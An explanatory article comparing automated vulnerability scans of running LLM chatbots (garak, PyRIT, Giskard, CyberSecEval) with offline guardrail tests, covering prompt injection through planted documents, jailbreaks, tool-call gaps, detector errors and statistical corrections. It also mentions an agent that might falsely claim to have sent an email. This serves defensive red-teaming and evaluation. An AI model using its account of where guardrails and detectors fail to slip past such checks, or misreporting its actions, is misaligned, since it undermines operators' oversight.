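# Vulnerability scans of running LLM systems and offline tests of their guardrails: what each shows and how they are combined

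## What is being tested, and where do the two kinds of test touch it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text, and a chatbot is an application built around one. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, but this training leaves gaps, so companies that deploy a chatbot usually add guardrails. A guardrail is a check, separate from the model's training, that blocks or changes an input, a reply or an action.

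There are two common ways to test such a system. A vulnerability scan automatically sends attack prompts to the running chatbot and judges the replies; garak is one open-source scanner. An offline test runs a single guardrail, apart from the chatbot, on stored examples already labeled harmful or harmless. Both tests produce a percentage, but the percentages measure different things because the scan tests the running chatbot and the offline test only the guardrail.

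### One request, from the user to the reply

Suppose a car dealer's website has a chatbot that answers questions about the cars, looks things up in the dealer's documents and can send emails to arrange test drives. A user asks it to write a threatening letter to a neighbour and send it.

The request first reaches the input guardrail, if the dealer has installed one. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, which documents the company's NeMo Guardrails library, this check can allow the request, alter it (for example, by masking a phone number) or reject it. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how the guardrail service of Amazon's cloud business handles a rejection. The service sends the user a message that the developer set in advance and discards the model's output.

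If the request passes, the application joins it to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. The dealer's system prompt might instruct the model to discuss only cars. This makes the model likelier to refuse other requests, but the system prompt cannot enforce the instruction, and the model may follow the user instead. According to *AI security testing*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, controls that exist only in a system prompt do not hold against prompt injection, the family of attacks in which planted text overrides the developer's instructions.

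The model itself comes next. It may refuse because of its training, or it may write the letter. Such a refusal does not come from a guardrail, although the user may not notice the difference.

Two other steps may take place before the reply goes out. The application may retrieve passages from the dealer's documents and add them to the prompt. This gives attackers a second route, since anyone who can edit a document can plant instructions in it. A retrieval guardrail can filter the passages first. The model may also propose a tool call, in this case to send the email. This step can cause harm even if the reply contains nothing harmful, because the chatbot may answer only "Done" after emailing the letter to the neighbour. NVIDIA's library has guardrails that control which actions may run and check their inputs and outputs.

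The configuration determines whether anything guards the tool call. Microsoft's Foundry documentation gives the example of an agent (a model that can act through tools) whose underlying model has a guardrail that checks for violent content. The agent has its own guardrail, which completely replaces the model's. It checks the user's messages and the final output for violence but not tool calls, so neither the text the agent sends to a tool nor the tool's response is scanned for violence.

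Last, the output guardrail examines the reply. On Amazon's service, it can replace the whole reply with a preset message or mask the sensitive parts. Microsoft also lets developers set a model's control to annotate only, which flags the content without blocking it. If the dealer's application doesn't act on the flag, the letter still reaches the user.

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* names guardrails after these positions (input, retrieval, execution, output) and adds dialog guardrails, which keep a conversation on set paths over several turns. Input and output guardrails are the most common. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (attacks that get a model past its safety training), also sorts them by method. Some apply fixed rules or patterns, some use a trained statistical classifier, and others prompt a further LLM for a judgement. Guardrails also differ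 in whether they examine single words, a whole message or the whole conversation so far. These differences affect testing because a fixed rule returns the same verdict every time but an LLM may not, and a file of single messages can't test a guardrail that examines whole conversations.

Wang and colleagues also write down when an attack on such a system succeeds. Let P be the prompt, R the model's reply and G the attacker's harmful goal. With a guardrail on the input, the attack succeeds if and only if

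$$\text{Assess}(P) = \text{allow} \;\wedge\; \text{Judge}(R, G) = \text{true}$$

In words, for an attack to succeed, the guardrail has to let the prompt through and the model has to produce what the attacker wanted. For an output guardrail, the first condition applies to R instead of P. If the dealer has both input and output guardrails, the attack must get past both and the model must still comply.

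### Where each test touches the path

Like a user, a scanner sends a prompt to its target and gets back the final reply. A component called the detector then decides whether that reply shows a failure. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) accepts as a target anything that takes text and returns text, from a bare model to a complete dialogue system. The choice of target determines what the result describes. A scanner pointed straight at the dealer's model bypasses every guardrail the dealer has installed, so OWASP tells testers to send their attacks to the system's own interface, with the production filters in place.

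The scanner can rarely determine from the final reply alone why an attack failed. The input guardrail may have blocked it, the model may have refused, or the output guardrail may have replaced the letter with an apology. A preset message shows that a guardrail was triggered, but not necessarily which one. The email is a worse problem because a reply that reads "Done" contains no trace of it. For effects like this, OWASP recommends detection downstream, where the action is carried out, over inspection of the model's output.

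An offline test touches the path at only one point, a single guardrail. The tester feeds it text and records the verdict. Cloud providers make this easy. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* describes a call that runs a guardrail on any text, marked as input or output, without invoking the chatbot's model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduces a later call that runs individual safeguards and returns numeric severity and confidence scores. The developer chooses the threshold for blocking, so a tester can change it and count again without another run.

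For an input guardrail, the stored examples are requests. For an output guardrail, they have to include replies, which a person or model wrote earlier, possibly in a different application. Neither test shows what the dealer's own model would have done with the request, or whether the application calls the guardrail at the right moment, or at all. The violence check in Microsoft's example could classify every stored example correctly, and the agent's tool calls would still bypass it.

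### "Runtime" and "offline"

A runtime scan sends its own prompts to a running LLM system and does not monitor real users' traffic. The system may be the production chatbot or a staging copy (a private duplicate that developers keep for trials). Derczynski and colleagues intend their scanner, garak, for use both during development and after deployment. Vendors often use "runtime" to mean protection of live traffic instead. Microsoft, for example, uses it for controls that check an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls against a policy while the agent works. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) lists "runtime behavior analysis" separately from model evaluation, implementation testing and infrastructure assessment.

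"Offline" means apart from the application, but an offline test may still need a live model. One of NVIDIA's guardrails works by asking an LLM whether a message is acceptable, so an offline test of it calls the LLM for every stored example. These calls can fail for reasons that have little to do with the guardrail's judgement. NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports a run from March 2024 with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro as the checking model, in which 36 of 100 harmful prompts triggered a model error. An offline score can also go out of date because the model behind the guardrail changes. AWS periodically updates the models in its guardrail service without any action by the customer, and advises customers to keep testing.

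### What the percentages count

The same NVIDIA page has a set of round numbers that will do for definitions. The models are from 2023 and long out of date, but the arithmetic is not. NVIDIA took 100 prompts that people had labelled harmful and 100 that people had labelled helpful, and ran its moderation guardrails on them. With GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct as the checking model, the counts were these:

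| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 78 | 22 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 3 | 97 | 100 |

The guardrail's recall, the share of harmful examples it flags, is 78% (78 of 100). Its false positive rate, the share of harmless examples it flags, is 3% (3 of 100). Its precision, the share of flagged examples that are harmful, is about 96% (78 of 81).

Precision depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Half of NVIDIA's prompts were harmful, but a car dealer's customers would surely send a smaller share. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the guardrail would flag 78 of those and 297 of the 9,900 harmless ones, with the same recall and false positive rate as before. Only 78 of the 375 flagged requests would be harmful, so precision would fall to about 21% and most of the people blocked would have done nothing wrong.

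A scan measures the attack success rate, which is hits divided by attempts. A hit is a reply that the detector counts as a successful attack. Some tools instead report the protection rate, which is one minus the attack success rate. A scanner may send each prompt several times, so there can be more attempts than prompts.

The 22 missed prompts give a pass guardrail rate of 22%. Wang and colleagues use this term for the share of attacks that get past the guardrail, which is one minus recall, and distinguish it from the attack success rate. The attack success rate also depends on the model. Suppose a scanner sends the same 100 harmful prompts, once each, to a chatbot behind this guardrail. Suppose also that the model alone would comply with 20 of them and that the detector makes no mistakes. If the guardrail blocks all 20, the attack success rate is 0%. If it misses all 20, the rate is 20%,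 the same as with no guardrail. Recall is 78% in both cases. So even when the prompts are identical, an offline score does not determine the attack success rate, because the rate also depends on whether the guardrail and the model fail on the same prompts.

A scan that contains only attacks has nothing that corresponds to the second row of the table, so it can't produce a false positive rate. A chatbot that refused every request would pass the whole scan.

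### How far the comparison with software testing holds

Programmers have long tested at both levels. A unit test runs one component in isolation and compares the result with the specification, and an offline test of a guardrail works in much the same way. A network scanner probes a service from outside and works from the responses. Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a well-known network scanner, with prompts in place of network packets. As with other software, every component of an LLM system can pass its own tests while the assembled system fails, and a scan from outside can find the failure without locating the faulty part.

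Tests of an LLM are less repeatable than ordinary unit tests. A unit test should give the same result each time, and programmers treat it as broken if it doesn't. An LLM's replies are partly random, so the same prompt may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Wang and colleagues therefore define the attacker's aim as a probability of success, and OWASP asks testers to run their attacks repeatedly and report rates instead of a single pass or fail. If a prompt succeeds one time in twenty, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A scan with ten repeats would therefore miss the weakness more often than not, while an attacker who kept trying would soon find it.

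The other problem is the specification, because whether a reply counts as a failure depends on the application's policy, meaning what its owner will and will not allow. Most shops would let a chatbot quote a price, but OWASP gives the example of a car dealer for whom this may be unacceptable, since the quote might be legally binding. Derczynski and colleagues write that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". Even a precise policy may be impossible to enforce exactly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string, a guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof does not give an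 error rate for any guardrail in use.

In a scan, the policy is built into the detector. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, concede that what makes a reply invalid "may be subjective". They describe Giskard, a scanner that uses a description of the application and a list of safety requirements to write its attacks and judge the replies. In an offline test, the policy is built into the labels. Whoever labelled the examples decided what counts as harmful, probably without a car dealer in mind, and would almost certainly have labelled a request for a price as harmless.

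## How does a scanner probe a running system?

In late 2024 Brokman and colleagues compared four open-source scanners: NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and Giskard, from the company of the same name. The tools differ a good deal but share a basic design. Each tool's test suite pairs every detector with an attacker, which supplies prompts meant to elicit a particular kind of failure. The detector, which checks the replies, has to suit the attack because failures look so different. For example, searching a reply for insults won't reveal that the chatbot has recommended a software package that doesn't exist.

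Some attackers work through a fixed list of prompts. This takes few resources and makes two scans easier to compare, because every target receives the same prompts. But Derczynski and colleagues point out that developers fix the failures a public list exposes, and that the list may end up in a model's training data. Scores then rise while the prompts become less representative of real attacks. Other attackers are LLMs that write their prompts during the scan. They can use a description of the application or react to its replies, but two runs may then contain different attacks.

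Detectors can also be fixed or LLM-based. A fixed detector searches the reply for certain words or patterns. An LLM-based detector reads the reply, often together with the attack prompt and a list of what the application must not do, and returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. The scanner then adds up the verdicts in a report. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) names the attack success rate as the most prominent figure in such reports. Any mistakes the detector makes are included in that rate.

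### A garak run, step by step

The tester starts garak from the command line and names the target. Garak runs every probe its developers have marked as active, unless the tester picks particular ones.

In garak, a generator is the code that sends a prompt to the target and returns the text of the reply. Each probe sends its prompts through the generator, sometimes thousands in one run. The probes cover jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaks of training data, toxic language, malicious code and false claims, among other failures. An optional component called a buff alters the prompts before they reach the target, for example by paraphrasing them. Derczynski and colleagues compare this to fuzzing, a software test that feeds a program many altered inputs to see which ones break it.

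A component called the harness runs the procedure. By default, garak runs the probes one at a time and applies each probe's recommended detectors. An alternative harness, described in garak's *Managing it*, applies every chosen detector to the replies from every chosen probe.

Many of garak's detectors look for keywords, such as a phrase that appears only when a jailbreak has worked. These detectors find only what their developers anticipated. Another detector checks whether the software packages a model recommends exist in a public repository. Others are trained classifiers that detect, for instance, toxic language or misleading claims.

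A detector scores each reply, and another component, which garak calls an evaluator, turns the score into a verdict simply by applying a threshold. According to garak's *Scan evaluation*, a score of 0.5 or more is a hit by default. NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema* lets the tester set the threshold anywhere from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.8, a reply that scored 0.6 would no longer be a hit, so two scans with different thresholds can give different hit rates for identical replies.

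garak writes every prompt, reply and score to a log, and copies the hits to a separate hit log. It also produces a summary page, which can group the results under different lists of risks, OWASP's among them. The choice of list changes where the failures appear to cluster. For the dealer, the hit log is probably the most useful of these files, since somebody can read the replies and decide whether they break the dealer's own rules.

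One of the probes that Derczynski and colleagues describe holds a conversation, while most follow a set script. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on dialogues in which other models eventually produced toxic text. The trained model reads the target's last reply and writes the next message. In conversations of five exchanges, all seven models they tested gave toxic replies, ranging from 1.0% of replies for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. These models are old, and garak's package page still labels the probe a prototype. garak can save the successful attacks from its scans and use them to retrain the attacking model.

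### Connecting a guarded application

The tester can use garak's REST generator to probe the dealer's application and not just the model underneath. The generator works with any REST endpoint (a web address where one program sends requests to another) that returns plain text or JSON, a common data format, and the tester describes the endpoint in a short file. AppSec Santa, a site that lists security tools, reports that garak 0.14.1 added a connector for WebSocket, which live chat services use to keep a connection open.

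Scanning the bare model with the same probes is also useful. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes an automated assessment that can target either a bare model or one combined with guardrails. Suppose the attack success rate is 20% for the dealer's bare model and 4% for the application. The 16-point difference is the combined effect of the guardrails, the system prompt and whatever else the application adds. The tester can take the system prompt out of the comparison by giving the bare model the dealer's prompt instead of the one-line placeholder in garak's default configuration.

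When a guardrail blocks an attack and returns a preset message, garak passes the message to the detector like any other reply, and the detector will usually find nothing wrong with it. The results can be incomplete or misleading if the application returns an error or an empty reply instead. Derczynski and colleagues could not get full results for models from the company Cohere because its interface rejected their toxic prompts, as an input guardrail is supposed to do. garak leaves replies that it cannot score out of the total. If a guardrail blocked half the attempts and they came back as errors, the attack success rate would be double what it would be if they were counted as safe replies. An empty reply can also count as a failure, since some probes contain a false claim that the target must refute to pass. Before a long scan, the tester should therefore find out what the application returns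 when it blocks a request.

Derczynski and colleagues warn that garak can affect production systems and that testers need permission to use it. The dealer's chatbot can send emails, so a successful attack might send real ones. This is a good reason to scan a staging copy whose email tool can't reach outside addresses.

### From replies to a percentage

By default, garak sends each prompt five times (the package page still gives an older figure of ten), with a soft limit of 256 prompts per probe. Suppose one probe sends 256 prompts to the dealer's chatbot and the detector counts 64 hits:

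$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{prompts} \times \text{replies per prompt}} = \frac{64}{256 \times 5} = 5\%$$

This pools all 1,280 replies, which hides how the hits fall. They might come from 64 different prompts that each worked once, or from 13 prompts that worked almost every time. An attacker can keep trying, so the number of prompts that work at least once matters too. garak's *Reporting* describes a second measure for this, hit@k, the chance that at least one of k tries with a prompt succeeds. If a prompt received n replies and c of them were hits, the estimate is

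$$\text{hit@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k replies, picked at random from the n, include no hits. For a prompt with one hit in five replies, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. garak averages the estimates over all prompts. In the dealer's case, hit@5 would be 25% if the hits came from 64 prompts and about 5% if they came from 13. The attack success rate would be 5% in both cases.

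garak now adds a confidence interval to any attack success rate that rests on at least 30 results. It uses the bootstrap, a method that draws many new samples from the results and observes how much the rate moves. One example in the documentation gives a rate of 45.23% with a 95% interval from 40.50% to 50.30%. If garak has accuracy figures for the detector, which its developers measure on labelled replies as garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains, the interval takes the detector's errors into account. Otherwise garak assumes that the detector is perfect. AppSec Santa dates this feature to version 0.14.1, the release after February 2026's version 0.14.0.

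The attack success rate over all probes means much less than the rate for one probe. In tests by Brokman and colleagues, garak's own detectors counted about 20% of its attacks as successful in one category and almost 70% in another. A tester could therefore raise or lower the overall rate by choosing different probes. In garak's *FAQ*, the developers answer "No" when asked whether the results are scientifically valid, and they rule out comparing scores from different probes.

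### Placing the target against other models

A rate of 5% is hard to interpret without knowing how other systems do on the same probe. garak's developers therefore run the probes on a reference set of models and record the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) for each pair of probe and detector. They work with the protection rate, which they call the pass rate. As garak's *Calibration* explains, a target's result then becomes a Z-score:

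$$Z = \frac{\text{target's protection rate} - \text{mean of the reference set}}{\text{standard deviation of the reference set}}$$

Suppose the dealer's chatbot has a protection rate of 40% on some probe, and the reference models average 25% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The chatbot's Z-score is +1.5, which garak would class as much better than average, even though 60% of the attacks succeed. Conversely, a target that resists nearly every attack can score below average because the reference models resist even more.

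The developers look for recent reference models in a range of sizes, with no more than two from any one provider, and prefer models with open weights, which are easier to test. The Z-score is therefore a slightly odd measure for the dealer's chatbot, which has guardrails that many of the reference models presumably lack. A high score may show only that an application with guardrails does better than a model without them.

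The developers also replace old models in the reference set from time to time because they become too weak to be a useful comparison, but they do this rarely enough that users can still compare their scans. If a new set averaged 45% on the same probe, with the same spread, the dealer's Z-score would fall from +1.5 to -0.5 even if the chatbot had not changed. To follow the chatbot over time, the dealer would do better to record the attack success rates and rerun the same version of garak.

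### One number for the whole scan

In 2024 Derczynski and colleagues argued that it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because each user configures the scan differently. The tool now offers an overall score, but its *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* recommends the score only for people who absolutely need a single number.

garak first gives each result two grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), one for the protection rate and one for the Z-score, and keeps the lower. A good Z-score therefore can't make up for a poor protection rate. It then sorts the results by the importance of the probe. garak ranks its probes in tiers, and those that indicate a security risk generally rank higher. Only tiers 1 and 2 count towards the overall score. Within each tier garak takes the harmonic mean, which low grades pull down more than they would an ordinary average, and then it weights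 tier 1 twice as heavily as tier 2.

If the dealer's chatbot had grades of 5, 5 and 2 in tier 1 and 4 and 4 in tier 2, the harmonic means would be 3.3 and 4.0, and the overall score would be 3.6. The 2 marks a serious weakness and lowers the overall score, but a manager who saw only the 3.6 would not know about it. According to the documentation, relying on the score instead of the full report is a security risk, "without exceptions". The developers also expect an unchanged target to score worse on newer versions of garak, so only scores from the same version and configuration are comparable.

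### Scans that take account of the application

Most of garak's probes pair one attack technique with one unwanted behaviour. A newer feature separates the two, though garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes it as experimental and incomplete as of July 2026. The tester chooses a technique, such as role-play, and a set of behaviours, such as hate speech or giving away product keys. Garak then uses the technique to try to elicit each behaviour and reports which combinations worked. If role-play elicits only product keys, the dealer has a much narrower problem than if it elicits every behaviour on the list.

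The feature also checks what the target does when a user simply asks, without an attack. garak's term for the result is the observed policy. This check is needed because an attack proves little if it elicits something the chatbot would have given to anyone. The dealer can also write a policy stating which behaviours are acceptable, and garak can list where the observed policy differs from it.

This only works for behaviours in garak's own catalogue. Its developers drew the catalogue mostly from published research on attacks, and they haven't yet written tests for every behaviour in it. A ban on quoting car prices may well not be covered. The tester could write a new probe for it in Python, but according to garak's *Writing a Probe*, they would still have to label the target behaviour with a code from the catalogue, so they would have to choose the nearest match.

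garak also has a newer probe for agents. An attacking LLM examines each tool the agent can use, looks for weaknesses and then tries to exploit them over several turns. If the tester hasn't listed the tools, garak can get the list by asking the agent. garak's matching detector sends each reply to a separate LLM, which decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge works from the conversation, so it has no independent evidence that the dealer's chatbot really sent an email, and an agent that falsely claimed to have sent one might count as a hit. garak's documentation also advises testers to use different models as attacker, target and judge, because a model that plays more than one of these roles may cause the scan to miss failures.

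### How the other scanners differ

Brokman and colleagues tested garak 0.9 and described it as a tool that evaluates responses by string matching, but some of its detectors now use other methods. The table updates their comparison where the tools' documentation shows a change. The CyberSecEval row describes the late 2024 version.

| Scanner | How it makes attacks | Single or multi-turn | Customisation | Judging |
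|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Mostly fixed prompts, with an attacking LLM in some probes | Mostly single, with some conversations | New probes in Python, choice of behaviours | Keywords, classifiers, some LLM judges |
| PyRIT | An attacking LLM, or a person's prompt that the tool varies | Both | Tester can edit the instructions to attacker and judge | LLM judges and other scorers, which testers can combine |
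| Giskard | Fixed and LLM-written prompts | Single in late 2024 | Automatic, from a description of the application | Fixed and LLM judges, with explanations |
| CyberSecEval | Fixed prompts, many from a database of insecure code | Single | Requires expertise in security and AI | Rules and pattern matching |

PyRIT gives the tester the most control. In its multi-turn attacks, one LLM talks to the target while another decides after each reply whether the attack has succeeded and, if not, whether to continue. Each of these attempts is a whole conversation, so a 30% success rate in PyRIT is not comparable with 30% of single replies in garak. Microsoft's *Combining & Stacking Scorers* shows how testers can build a judge from smaller ones by reversing a verdict, turning a numerical score into a yes or no with a threshold, or applying a judge to the entire conversation. Microsoft's *pyrit.score*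 describes a way to look up the judges' accuracy figures, which helps a tester choose between them.

Giskard automates more of the scan. Its attacks and its judge both follow a list of safety requirements, and in the version that Brokman and colleagues tested, an LLM could write that list from a description of the application. If the dealer's description says that the chatbot must never quote a price, Giskard can test for that, but if the description omits the rule, the attacks and the judge may both miss it. The current scan also covers agents. Giskard's *Excessive Agency* lists probes that try to make an agent use functions beyond its authority, open another user's records or run commands on the underlying computer. The second kind is relevant to a dealer whose chatbot can look up customers' test drives. Giskard's *Harmful Content Generation* describes probes that generate their own attack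 messages, and links them to OWASP's risk categories.

CyberSecEval is mainly a test for models that write code. It takes examples of insecure code from a database and gives the model either the lines just before the flaw or a written description of the task. Its detector then uses rules written by Meta's security experts to check whether the model's code has the same weakness. CyberSecEval also includes attacks that try to extract sensitive information, which are the only part a car dealer would have much use for.

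## What can a scan result establish?

Suppose a scan gets the dealer's chatbot to reveal another customer's phone number, and an employee reads the reply and confirms that the number is real. The dealer now knows that the chatbot can leak customers' data. A scan without hits shows only that its prompts, on that day, produced no replies that its detectors flagged as failures.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the first kind of result an "existence proof" and distinguish it from attack success rates used as measurements. A single reply is enough for an existence proof. A rate can be misleading because of badly chosen prompts, detector errors or chance.

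### What a confirmed hit proves

A confirmed hit proves a weakness only in the scanned configuration, including its system prompt, guardrails and temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's replies are). garak logs the model's parameters, so the dealer can later look up the model settings behind a hit. If the configuration has changed since, only a new test can show whether the weakness is still there. A few failed attempts to reproduce the hit don't prove that the weakness is gone, because the replies are partly random.

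To confirm a hit, someone has to check the detector's verdict and whether the reply violates the application's policy. For example, one of garak's jailbreak detectors looks for a marker that appears when the model has taken on a role the attacker gave it. A reply can contain the marker but nothing harmful. The verdict would then be correct by the detector's definition, but the dealer might see nothing worth fixing.

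The prompts can be at fault too. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. One only asked how adult websites charge their subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Seven others were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those successes were probably replies that the policy permits.

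### How often detectors are wrong

Most of the direct evidence on scanners' detectors comes from two studies by overlapping teams at Fujitsu. In the first, Brokman and colleagues ran their four scanners against Llama 3, Command-R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small, and labelled 1,045 replies by hand to check the detectors. garak had the largest error. It did worst in one category of attacks on Command-R, where it reported a 23% success rate with a margin of error of 26%, which the researchers equate with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. Most of its other margins were between 10% and 19%. The researchers left out ambiguous replies, so all these figures describe only how detectors do on clear cases.

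The LLM-based detectors in PyRIT and Giskard had lower margins on average, with PyRIT's the lowest, but that ranking is uncertain. One of PyRIT's margins is 0.01%, but the researchers labelled only 120 of the attacks in that category, so a single mistake would be 0.8%. A few published margins may also be fractions printed as percentages. If so, PyRIT's lead over Giskard disappears.

Fixed detectors and LLM judges both made mistakes that a person would not. One fixed detector counted a reply as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the model was agreeing to write unethical content. Another missed a hit because the reply lacked a colon. An LLM judge identified harmful information in a reply but passed it because another part of the reply was a refusal. In Giskard, an LLM added an unfounded requirement that the chatbot offer users a way to report problems, and the judge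 then marked a good refusal as a failure.

Erez and colleagues studied a newer version of garak, 0.13.2, by scanning Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini three times each, which produced about 23,000 replies. They judged every reply with two detectors, garak's default for that attack (usually a set of fixed rules) and an LLM, Grok 4.1, with general instructions for recognising a successful attack. Since both judged the same replies, any difference in the results came from the judging. The detectors disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

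Because disagreement alone doesn't show which detector is wrong, the researchers added a third judge, GPT-5.2, for the 22 unstable categories. It followed a step-by-step procedure and did not see the other verdicts. Measured against its verdicts, garak's default detectors were right 72% of the time and Grok 89%. The default detectors did better than Grok in four categories, so the best result, 89.9%, came from replacing 17 detectors with Grok and keeping the rest. Replacing all 22 added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15, but the first few replacements raised accuracy to 82% for 15 cents.

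These accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2's verdicts being correct. The paper's first author checked them by labelling 200 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. That is encouraging, but one author's labels are weak evidence for treating GPT-5.2 as the standard, and Grok and GPT-5.2 may make the same mistakes, which would inflate Grok's score. In the category with 97% disagreement, which concerns misleading claims, garak's default detector agreed with GPT-5.2 on 2% of replies. Random guessing would agree far more often, so the two were probably applying opposite criteria.

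According to the paper's abstract, reported scores can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the detector. The paper's intervals are limits on how far a score could move, and the researchers did not observe a shift of that size. They calculated each interval as the attack success rate plus or minus the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. If the two judges disagree on 30 replies out of 100, their attack success rates could differ by up to 30 points, but the rates would be identical if 15 of the disagreements went each way. For the category on controversial topics, the published accuracies imply an interval wider than the abstract's, at about 40 points either way.

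garak's developers, who test their own detectors on labelled replies, summarise each detector's accuracy in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. garak classes an F1 score above 0.8 as excellent and one above 0.6 as good. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 score of 0.64, so garak would class it as good even though it misses half of the failures. The dealer should therefore look at the recall as well as the class.

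Not every detector has these scores, and some of the labels come from LLMs, so the problem of shared mistakes applies here too. The developers also warn that F1 may not be very informative for a detector that searches for a fixed marker. A low score may only mean that the labelled replies include failures the detector was never designed to find.

### Correcting a rate for the detector's mistakes

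If the detector's error rates are known, the tester can correct the attack success rate. The calculation uses the detector's sensitivity, another name for recall, and its specificity, the share of safe replies that it correctly passes. garak's metrics file lists specificity as "pass recall". The hits in a scan are a mixture of real failures that the detector caught and safe replies that it wrongly flagged. In slightly different notation, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

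$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a scan reports an attack success rate of 20%. If the detector misses 37% of successful attacks, as in garak's worst case, its sensitivity is 0.63. If its specificity is 0.95, which is an assumption, the true rate is 0.15 divided by 0.58, or about 26%. The result depends heavily on that assumption:

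| Assumed specificity | True rate if the scan reports 20% | True rate if the scan reports 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 32% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 26% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 19% | Impossible |
| 0.80 | 0% | Impossible |

A missed attack lowers the observed rate and a false alarm raises it, so correcting for these errors can raise or lower the rate. At low rates, false alarms matter most because nearly all the replies are safe. The dealer's scan in the previous section had 64 hits in 1,280 replies, or 5%. A detector with a specificity of 0.95 would produce that many hits on average even if the chatbot never failed. An entry of "impossible" in the table means that false alarms alone should have produced more hits than the scan reported. Either the assumed specificity is too low, or chance produced unusually few hits.

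The formula also becomes unreliable as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, the point at which the detector flags safe and harmful replies at the same rate. The denominator is then close to zero, so a small error in either figure can greatly change the corrected rate.

The dealer could have an employee read some of the replies instead of borrowing error rates from somebody else's test. The employee can read all 64 hits. Suppose 40 of them are real failures, and a random 100 of the 1,216 replies that the detector passed contain two more. That suggests the detector missed about 24 failures, which would bring the total to about 64 and the true rate to about 5%. The detector's figure was right, but more than a third of its hits were wrong and it missed a similar number of failures.

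This estimate is rough too. If the replies are independent, two failures in a sample of 100 are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.2% to 7% among the passed replies, so the true attack success rate could be about 3% to 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the replies that the detector passed, so once the employee has read every hit, any remaining time is best spent reading more of the passed replies.

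### When a scan finds nothing

A scan with no hits still sets a limit on how high the attack success rate could plausibly be. Suppose that each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p) to the power n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

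The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 300 independent attempts without a hit, the upper bound is about 1%, and after 60 it is about 5%. A plain bootstrap, the method behind garak's confidence intervals, can't produce this bound. If the results contain no hits, the samples drawn from them won't either, so the interval will run from 0% to 0%.

The bound also assumes that the detector catches every successful attack. If it catches only 63% of them, 300 attempts without a hit are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.6% (1% divided by 0.63).

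Sixty prompts sent five times each yield 300 replies, but these are not 300 independent attempts. If a prompt has failed four times, it will probably fail the fifth time as well. In the extreme case, each prompt either always works or never does. The four repeats then add nothing, and the bound is 5% instead of 1%. Survey statisticians use a formula for the cases in between:

$$\text{effective number of attempts} = \frac{60 \times 5}{1 + (5-1)\rho}$$

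Here ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same result). At a correlation of 0.5, the 300 replies are equivalent to about 100 independent attempts, and the bound is about 3%. The tester can't estimate the correlation from a scan with no hits because all the results are identical, so the cautious choice is to count prompts instead of replies. Erez and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and scanned each model three times. Repeated replies at that setting are nearly identical, so their 23,000 replies provide much less evidence than 23,000 independent replies would.

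How much more repeats help depends on what the tester wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeats help measure the first because they average out the randomness in the replies. They help less with the second, which mainly requires more questions. The balance varies by task. NIST describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On one, results were fairly consistent when a model repeated a question but differed a lot between questions. On the other, more of the variation came from repeated answers to the same question.

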